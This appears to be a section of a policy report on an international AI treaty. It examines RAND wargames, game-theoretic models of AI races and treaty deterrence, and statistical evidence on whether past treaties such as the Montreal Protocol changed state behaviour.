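Nobody in these exercises played China, so the groups could recommend cooperation without facing an opponent who might refuse it, demand something in return, or agree and then cheat. RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so a bad decision in the first turn could not cause a worse crisis in the second. By Schneider's definition, the exercise had too few consequences. It was designed to find gaps in American preparations and did that well, but it couldn't test whether a treaty would hold.

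### Other exercises with officials

Another RAND scenario, *Two Moonshots*, shows how much the results depend on who takes part. In it, American intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and a US company later claims to have reached it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, across six runs, participants who emphasised safety risks favoured actions that could lead to an entente with China, even if the United States gave up some of its advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's.

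The groups all faced the same crisis, and their recommendations depended largely on what they believed about the danger. An organiser who invited more safety researchers would presumably see more support for an entente. The number of groups that favour a treaty is therefore a poor guide to whether a real government would favour one, unless the players hold roughly the same views as its officials.

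*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. They faced a problem close to diplomacy among allies. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the original developer.

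The officials debated whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. They concluded that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis, so they wanted multilateral arrangements that could start working quickly. This is an argument for setting up an institution before it is needed. However, the officials spent only a few hours on the problem and did not have to agree on the institution's rules or budget.

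*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In a scenario about an AI-designed virus, participants discussed monitoring as a capability for the American government. They proposed better tracking of who was acquiring such weapons and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their highest priority was earlier warning of outbreaks.

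Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials took the roles of the United States and China and anticipated each country's moves in an AI race. They met in the White House Situation Room. This may be the most realistic game, but its details remain classified.

### Do players decide as governments do?

Some evidence suggests that role-playing predicts real decisions better than solitary thought does. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting how conflicts turned out. Both experts and novices forecast badly when asked to put themselves in another person's position. When people took the roles of the parties and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often, probably because one person can't easily work out how several people with different aims will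 react to each other.

This suggests that games predict better than an expert's unaided guess, but it doesn't show that games about AI are accurate. Researchers could check those predictions because the real conflicts had known outcomes. No AI treaty has yet produced an outcome to check against, and designers of AI games also have to invent technology that doesn't exist.

Political scientists value wargames partly because they can be used to study events that lack precedents. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that games let researchers study rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. They also argue that games have ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the real one. Games about AI crises probably reproduce confusion, time pressure and suspicion well, but they reproduce the stakes poorly,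 because a player who breaks a treaty loses nothing except perhaps the other players' respect.

Players' biases are less of a problem than they seem. Avin and colleagues cite studies in which people interpreted the same information differently depending on their assigned role. Real defence ministers probably do this too, so a game that removed the bias would be less realistic. RAND, though, tells participants to represent the responsibilities of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. Its exercises show what the participants would advise, which may differ a lot from what a particular president would do.

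An article in Lawfare criticizes wargames more generally, arguing that a single game shows one possible future, which may not be the most likely one, and that the staff who interpret the players' orders bias the result. The first criticism matters less if the aim is to find moves that planners have overlooked, since one group was enough to reveal the problem with telecommunications. But claims about how often treaties survive, or whether inspections help, require many games with the same rules.

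Few AI games have been repeated in this way. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs in a year across nine scenarios, fewer than six per scenario on average. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs, but RAND sometimes changes a scenario between runs, as it did slightly with *Robot Insurgency*. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 43 games, no one assigned some groups to play with inspectors and others without, so those games were not a controlled comparison either.

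An experiment could compare games with and without treaty inspectors, but it would take a lot of games. Suppose treaties survived in 15 of 20 games with inspectors and in 10 of 20 without. If inspectors made no difference and the 25 surviving treaties were spread at random over the 40 games, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 19% of the time. So 40 games, nearly as many as Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran in four years, might not be enough to tell whether inspectors help, even if the true effect were large. The designers would also have to choose how often inspectors catch cheating, as they would in a mathematical model of an AI race.

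## Mathematical models of races, monitoring and penalties

In a mathematical model, the chance that inspectors catch a cheater is an explicit number, so anyone can change it and work out how the results differ.

### When cheating pays

The simplest model of deterrence has one state deciding, once, whether to cheat on a treaty. Let G be its gain from cheating, p the chance that others detect it, q the chance that detection leads to a penalty, and S the size of the penalty. The state complies if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

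p × q × S > G

Suppose that a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 20 if it is punished. If an inspectorate detects 90% of violations but other states punish only 30% of those it reports, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4, which is less than the gain from cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 6. An inspectorate that detects 70% of violations would deter the state if others punished 80% of them, because the expected penalty would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. With these values, no inspectorate can deter cheating unless other states punish more than half of the violations it reports.

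In the formula, a punished cheater keeps its gain. If others can also take the gain away, a punished cheater loses 30 instead of 20, but the first inspectorate still fails, with an expected loss of 8.1.

In Scher and colleagues' treaty, China can veto a finding against itself. For any penalty that requires such a finding, q is therefore close to zero for China, however good the inspectors are. The treaty relies instead on the threat that another member will act alone.

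An institution can change p, q or S, but no data determine their values for an AI treaty. G is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how valuable a government thinks a secret lead in AI would be.

### Repeated dealings

States usually deal with each other more than once, so a state that cheats also risks losing the treaty's future benefits. Suppose the treaty is worth 2 a year to the state, the state values each year at 90% of the year before, and its rivals would abandon the treaty for good if they detected a violation. If caught, the state would lose benefits from next year onwards that are worth 18 to it today.

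This makes the inspectorate effective despite its weak follow-through. A 90% chance of losing 18 adds 16.2 to the expected penalty of 5.4, for a total of 21.6. Good monitoring is now enough, because a rival can leave a treaty without anyone else's vote.

The result depends on how much a state values the future. A state that expects AI to upend the balance of power soon might value next year only half as much as this one. The future of the treaty is then worth just 2 and the total falls to 7.2, so the state cheats.

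Reciprocity also depends on the victim still being able to respond. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that it works through the threat of future retaliation, which a single violation involving transformative AI might make impossible. They compare this to being the first state with nuclear weapons. Repeated dealings should therefore help more against small violations, such as an undeclared cluster of chips, than against a secret project that could end in superintelligence.

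### A race with no referee

The gain from cheating depends partly on what the race would be like without a treaty. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

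A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by taking risks.

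For each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
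| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is unsurprising that more teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous. The surprise is that information does too.

If neither of the two bitter rivals in the top row knows anything about capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But because it wins half the time, it also raises its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. It gains nothing, so both teams stay completely safe.

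If both teams' capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on how close the teams are. A leader with a margin of 1 or more can be completely safe, because its rival cannot catch up even by abandoning all precautions. A leader with a margin of 0.2 has to cut its safety level to 0.2 before the rival gives up, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. Because the strongest team always wins, their risk-taking leads to disaster mainly when every team is weak.

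The order of the last two columns doesn't always hold. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. But ignorance is the safest of the three in every case that Armstrong and colleagues plot.

The model contains no treaty, inspector or penalty. An institution could affect the race only by changing the enmity between teams, the number of teams or what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also mention agreements to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but do not model such an agreement. The values of µ and e are not based on data.

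The result is a stronger argument against transparency that comes before any limits than against inspections. Teams in this model learn about each other but remain free to use the knowledge as they like, whereas inspectors who enforce a limit on training restrain the states they inform. Scher and colleagues' gradual route to a treaty includes a step in which the US and China exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems before they have agreed to restrict them.

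### How much luck there is in the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a parameter m, the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

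Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public reduces the danger. States that learn they are far apart can relax, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners achieves little even in a close race, so public information is safer than private information. When decisiveness (m) is high, the danger from close races dominates and public information is worse. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous option above about m = 6.

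Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961, the US had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close rival and led the US to speed up its delayed satellite programme.

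These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test the model. The model is about accidents with a new technology, and the main danger of building a thousand missiles was presumably war. Emery-Xu and colleagues also admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and they infer it from how confident scientists sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that luck played a large part in the race. By 1942 the range had narrowed considerably.

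In this model, an institution changes what states know about each other, and it might also reduce enmity. No data establish the value of m for AI, so a designer cannot tell from the model whether a disclosure rule would make the race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. If so, disclosure would help early on and do harm near the end. They leave agreements between the states to future research.

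Enmity has a similar role in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models when a state deploys a technology before learning to use it safely. If enmity between the rivals is only moderate, the state that is behind does not deploy prematurely unless it catches up with the leader. An institution that kept enmity moderate could therefore prevent some reckless deployment without inspecting anything. However, enmity between governments is no easier to measure than decisiveness.

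### When penalties do harm

In the race models described so far, players calculate their best move. In evolutionary game theory, players instead copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race for supremacy in some use of AI. Developers need several rounds of work to reach the target, and those who arrive first share a large prize. Each developer can work safely or save time by skipping precautions.

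*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later summary of the model, describes three regions of outcomes. In one, safe work is best for society and spreads by itself. In another, society does better if developers take risks and innovate quickly, and they do. In the region between them, safe work would be better for everyone but unsafe work spreads, so regulation is needed only there.

A regulator who penalises all unsafe work reduces it in the region with the conflict, but also suppresses useful innovation where speed was the better choice. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares this policy with one that penalises only developers who voluntarily promised to be safe. The narrower policy greatly reduces unsafe work where there is a conflict and avoids over-regulation elsewhere.

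A treaty that binds only its members resembles the narrower policy, while Scher and colleagues' treaty, which also threatens non-members, resembles penalties for all. The comparison doesn't settle which is better for AI. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) notes that the risk in this kind of race falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone. But if MIRI's fear of an AI that kills everyone is justified, there is no region in which society should want developers to skip precautions. Also, a government that intends to skip precautions can decline to promise anything.

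The institution's parameters here are the penalty for unsafe work, the chance of detecting it, and whether the penalty applies only to those who made a promise earlier. The regions are derived mathematically, and no data show which of them describes the competition between the US and China.

### A pause with a closing date

Two recent models deal directly with agreements on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about mechanisms built into AI chips, uses a deliberately simple model of two blocs that can keep an agreement or restart the race. The agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a bloc's chance of winning. The institution affects stability through how quickly it verifies compliance. If verification is almost in real time, a defector might have only hours to complete a decisive move. The paper does not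 estimate how large the defector's advantage would be.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in much more detail. Two countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead, and if it halted while the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the lead because most of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

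During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep accumulating chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project therefore catches up faster if it starts later. It takes 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the project and respond.

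Gan's payoffs fit the deterrence inequality. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if the race resumes. Successful cheating therefore adds 0.7 to its payoff, and being caught in time lowers the payoff from 3.2 to 1, a loss of 2.2. The leader would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting after a timely discovery, so it always responds, and q is 1. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 2.2 is about 0.7.

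This low figure depends on a response being certain. If the chance of a response were 0.3, as in the first example, even perfect detection would give only 0.66, and the treaty would fail. A 32% chance of detection also means that a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the treaty is worth. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the chance of detection at 32%. After two years they would need to find them about twice as fast as at the start, and the monitoring would cost more than the treaty is worth.

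| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The pause in Plan A lasts five years. Gan treats it as a requirement that any such plan be able to outlast its time limit.

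Equal computing power makes the problem worse. A follower six months behind the leader could then catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not begin a pause at the standard cost of monitoring.

Extreme danger can also make deterrence fail. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's own risk estimates, an open race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather lose its lead than restart the race, so its threat to do so isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. Advocates of a treaty often argue that the danger of AI will motivate states to keep it, but in this model the danger also makes states reluctant to punish a violation, at least if the only punishment is to start racing again. Sanctions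 or sabotage might be more credible.

In the model, the institution affects outcomes through the rate at which monitoring finds violations, the cost of monitoring, and the time needed to respond. No data determine these values. Gan says that the dates depend on the chosen inputs, and that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, so the model evaluates Plan A using assumptions about the technology made by the plan's supporters.

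As long as computing power grows during a pause, a fixed lead amounts to less and less time. This general result is more reliable than the dates. Limiting the supply of chips would slow the decline, which supports the contributor to Plan A who wanted to restrict chips rather than research. Even if a treaty passes all of Gan's tests, both countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

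In Gan's model, regulation in one country is no substitute for international coordination. A rule that slows the leading country's AI companies whenever the monthly risk gets too high lowers that country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But while the follower keeps racing, the global chance rises from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most when AI is most capable, which lets a less careful rival catch up.

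### Who governs, and when

The models show what an institution would have to change, but not what kind of institution could do it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager classify the options by who enforces the rules (professional groups, states or an international body) and by when they intervene (as a technology is developed, as it spreads or as people use it). This gives nine forms. The three that rely on professional groups share the first row of the table below.

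| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Experts agree on rules and shun those who break them | Too weak when cheating brings great wealth or power |
| National standards | States license and regulate the use of AI | States may exempt their militaries or cut corners to compete |
| Non-proliferation | A few states keep the technology from everyone else | The few can still race each other |
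| Technology caps | States limit development and retaliate against those who don't | Cheating is hard to detect in time |
| International verification | An agency monitors development and ensures compliance | A major power may refuse to let it in |
| International monopoly | One body controls the most advanced AI | A state could take over the body |
| International regulation | An organisation sets rules for use | Military development continues |

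They think only four arrangements could govern military AI: non-proliferation combined with norms of use, verified limits (caps or international verification), an international monopoly, and dominance by a single state or company. They consider non-proliferation the most feasible because it has strong precedents and lets the leading powers keep their advantage.

In these models, non-proliferation reduces the number of racers. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when enmity is high and information is public, which is still very dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly conclude, without giving figures, that non-proliferation is enough only if the remaining powers eventually lose their incentive to take risks, as the US and the Soviet Union did once another warhead added little to their security. Non-proliferation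 also weakens over time, because firms want to sell to excluded countries and powerful states overlook violations by their friends.

Verified limits would address the race itself by raising the chance that violations are detected. As in Gan's model, states would have to detect a violation, and be able to stop it, before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. Inspections may also expose military secrets, which is one reason states refuse them. And caps might keep rivals close together, so that if the treaty collapsed, many states would be within reach of the same breakthrough, which is when the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues is most dangerous.

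A monopoly would prevent a race by putting one organisation so far ahead that nobody else would try to compete. It would need less intrusive monitoring, but governments would have to trust whoever controlled it. The best-known precedent, the American Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' strongest objection to verified limits comes from their list of about 40 arms control agreements since 1868. They say it includes no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Major powers did give up biological weapons, but they had nuclear ones. The qualification about substitutes is reasonable, since states lose little by giving up a weapon they don't need. But it also makes the claim hard to refute. States have some alternative to almost any weapon, so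 a critic who found a successful treaty would have to show that the alternatives were worse.

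## Statistical studies of whether treaties change state behaviour

No AI treaty has a record to study, but states have been joining treaties on trade, torture and pollution for decades, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of this research and found consistent success only for treaties on trade and finance. In other areas, treaties with enforcement mechanisms seemed to do better, but this finding rests on so few cases that it is weak evidence for how to design an AI treaty.

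### The 2022 review

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year review in which his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect quantitatively. The team then combined the results of 82 of these studies into an overall estimate, a method called meta-analysis.

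The paper calls those 82 studies higher in quality. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote it, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these studies reported enough detail for the team to combine them. That is a weaker standard than quality, because a study can report its figures in full and still compare the wrong countries.

The review covers 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number in each policy area that had an enforcement mechanism.

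| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 in total | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four areas |

"No measurable effect" means that the researchers could not distinguish the pooled estimate from zero. In their brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write that many of these treaties have either not worked or not received enough rigorous study. The title suggests only the first of these two very different conclusions.

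Security treaties are the class closest to a limit on AI, but they are only some of the 28 in the last row, so there is little evidence about them. The review also left out treaties between just two countries, such as the arms control agreements between the US and the Soviet Union, so it has no direct evidence on a deal between only the US and China.

The size of the effects is also hard to determine. The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, health and torture, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, Z is 2. A larger study might find the same 4% with a standard error of 1 point, which would raise Z to 4 even though the treaty is no more effective.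 The pooled results can therefore show that trade treaties reliably had effects in the intended direction, but a modeller can't use them to estimate by what percentage a treaty reduces violations.

### Two treaties with penalties

Hoffman and colleagues compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: transparency (members share information), oversight (somebody monitors them), complaint procedures (somebody rules on grievances) and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement of this kind.

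The result agrees with the simple model of deterrence. But outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental, so the analysis compares those two with everything else. If they dealt with easier problems or had members more willing to act, the comparison would overstate the effect of enforcement. No security treaty in the review had an enforcement mechanism, so the idea that penalties would make security treaties work is an extrapolation from pollution treaties.

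The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included "naming and shaming" in its definition, along with fines and legal penalties. By that standard, a human rights committee that publicly condemned a government would be enforcing its treaty, yet the final paper counted no human rights treaty as having enforcement. The treaties it covers include the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can order governments to compensate victims, which many people would call a penalty.

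Penalties also do little to deter a country that can leave the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had an enforcement system, but Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Kyoto's successor, the Paris Agreement, has no enforcement provisions, and the US withdrawal from it took effect on January 27, 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to first surrender its large clusters of chips, which seems less extreme given these withdrawals.

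### Why trade treaties do better

The success of trade treaties is the best-supported result in the review, and other researchers have confirmed it. *Does the WTO promote trade?* pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the World Trade Organization increases trade on average, although the estimates vary a lot with how each study was done. The paper finds no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Drabek and Iwasaki, who pooled 1,099 estimates from 41 studies, find that treaties protecting foreign investors increase foreign investment.

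Trade treaties probably work partly because they give powerful people a motive to carry them out. Exporters who gain access to a foreign market will lobby their government to comply. The benefit is also easy to withdraw, since a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Penalties can't be the whole explanation, because 11 of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had no enforcement mechanism. An AI treaty that gave members access to chips or advanced systems would have some of these advantages, and more of them than a treaty that only prohibited things.

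Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through United Nations agencies did not, and that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects. They suggest that a treaty gets weaker as more countries have to agree to its text. That is plausible, but economic organisations mostly write economic treaties, so the pattern may just reflect the exception for trade treaties. Negotiating among fewer countries would also leave more states outside the rules. In Özcan and colleagues' *Take-off* scenario, terrorists obtained their virus through such a gap.

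### How a useless treaty can look effective

All the studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled had to deal with the selection effect. A hypothetical example shows how badly this effect can mislead.

Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty against dumping toxic waste at sea. Fifty of them are careful, and each has a 10% chance of dumping waste in a given year. The other 50 are careless, and each has a 60% chance. Joining the treaty does not change any country's behaviour. But the promise is easy for careful countries to make, so 40 of them join, while only 10 careless ones do.

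| | Careful countries | Careless countries | Expected to dump in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40 | 25 | 50% |

A researcher who compared members with non-members might conclude that the treaty had reduced dumping from 50% to 20%. If she knew which countries were careful, she could compare careful members with careful non-members, find a rate of 10% in both groups, and see that the treaty had done nothing. In practice she has to use stand-ins for carefulness, such as wealth or democracy, and any difference in carefulness they miss biases her estimate of the treaty's effect.

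She could instead follow the same countries before and after they join. But suppose the 10 careless members joined because they had just elected governments that would have stopped the dumping anyway. Their rate falls from 60% to 10%, which lowers the rate for all members from 20% to 10%, while non-members stay at 50%. The treaty seems to have halved dumping among its members, even though it had no effect.

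Selection can also make a good treaty look harmful. Suppose 40 careless countries join for the publicity, only 10 careful ones join, and the treaty reduces the careless members' dumping rate from 60% to 45%. Members then dump at a rate of 38% and non-members at 20%, so a simple comparison would suggest that the treaty encourages dumping.

The problem with before-and-after comparisons may explain one of the review's odder results. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from the date the treaty took legal force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that treaties work mainly through socialising during negotiations. That is possible, but governments may also sign treaties when they already intend to change, in which case that intention would explain the effect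 measured from signing.

### The dispute over the International Monetary Fund

Some of the most careful work on selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the promise constrained them.

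When von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to comply, most of this effect disappeared. She argued that countries tended to accept Article VIII once they were able to comply with it. Simmons and a co-author replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that her method relied on strong assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed and was statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data would not necessarily bring its estimates closer to the truth. They also argued that selection bias accounted for little of the difference between the two sets of results.

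These data were much better than any that will exist for AI in the near future, because many countries accepted the same article at different times and payment restrictions are easy to observe. Competent researchers still disagreed about whether the effect was large or small. A modeller who needs a single number for the effect of joining an AI treaty therefore can't simply take one from the literature.

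### Human rights treaties

In 2002, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that had joined the United Nations Convention Against Torture later had higher levels of torture than countries that had not. She cautioned that her analysis could not separate the treaty's effect from whatever led countries to ratify it.

Worse-behaved governments are probably more likely to join human rights treaties, just as careless countries may join a dumping treaty for the publicity. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that authoritarian governments with a record of violating human rights are more likely to join these agreements, and conclude that joining has at best a small effect on how they behave. In an earlier paper, they argued that a dictator might sign a treaty he plans to break because openly violating it, at the risk of trouble later, shows his opponents how far he will go to stay in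 power.

Hoffman and colleagues' review has the same difficulty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of the treaties in the review, and was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring them. However, 120 developing countries that signed core treaties on civil rights and torture between 1986 and 2010 saw no detectable increase in aid, trade agreements or investment agreements, which suggests that any rewards were not material.

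Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child (191 had done so by 2001), which leaves very few non-members for comparison, so estimates of its effect depend heavily on the method used. Simmons used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on a factor that affects whether a country ratifies but has no other influence on the outcome. According to *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, she found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination and no significant effect on another common childhood vaccine. Neither result suggests that the treaty harms children.

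In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that human rights treaties work mainly through domestic politics. Citizens can cite a treaty in court, organise around it, and force their government to discuss it. She expected the effect to be small in stable democracies, which mostly respect these rights already, and in harsh dictatorships, where courts and campaigners have little power. She expected it to be largest in countries between the two.

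Other researchers agree that courts matter but disagree about where. *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* finds that the Convention Against Torture has no effect on repression where leaders are insecure, because they will do almost anything to stay in office. Secure leaders have more reason to worry about lawsuits and repress less. In *Human Rights Treaties Benefit the World's Most Oppressed* (Social Work Today, 2019), the political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter argues that treaties work best against the most repressive governments. If desperate leaders ignore treaties, a government that expects to lose a race for superintelligence might be equally hard to restrain.

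All of these studies need a measure of repression, and in 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that the usual measures were wrong. They come from the annual reports of monitors such as Amnesty International, which over the decades have looked harder and in more places, and have counted more acts as abuse. Suppose that torture cases in a country fall from 100 to 60, while the share that monitors find rises from 40% to 90%. Reported cases then rise from 40 to 54. After correcting for the changing standard, Fariss found that respect for human rights had improved over time, and that countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture did better rather than worse.

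His correction removes a measurement bias but not the selection effect, so it does not prove that the treaty caused the improvement. But it does make the claim that human rights treaties backfire much less convincing. The same bias could easily affect data from a new AI inspectorate. Its inspectors would presumably get better at finding undeclared chips, so known violations could rise in its first few years even if states were cheating less.

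### Bad faith or incapacity?

Researchers also disagree about why states break treaties. In 1993, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep their agreements, and that most violations happen because the text is ambiguous or because governments lack the money, staff or control over their territory to do what they promised. They proposed clarifying rules, settling disputes and helping struggling governments. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them as calling the effort to put deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

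The enforcement school, which includes Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, replied that this view relies on an unrepresentative set of treaties. States mostly sign shallow agreements, which require little more than they would have done anyway. These agreements need no sanctions because states gain little by breaking them. A deeper agreement requires a larger change in conduct, which makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger penalties. If states avoided every treaty that needed sanctions, we would expect to see high compliance without them.

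This objection limits what researchers can learn from compliance rates, but it doesn't show that penalties work. If states rarely sign deep treaties with strong penalties, there are few such treaties to study.

Both schools probably describe part of what would happen under an AI treaty. A small country might fail to declare a cluster of chips because it has no register of data centres, and a team of accountants would help more than a fine. But the US and China have plenty of capable officials, and a secret project to build superintelligence would be deliberate. The deeper the limits on AI, the more a treaty needs the enforcement school's remedies, and a full halt is about as deep as limits can get.

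### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest evidence that a treaty can change the conduct of almost every state comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Those chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the treaty with putting the ozone layer on course to recover and with delaying climate tipping points.

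The Protocol combined remedies from both schools. From the beginning, it restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country could not attract the industry by refusing to join. Members that broke the rules also risked losing access to markets, which made cheating less profitable. Later, a fund began to pay the costs of developing countries that had to replace their equipment, so those that wanted to comply could afford to.

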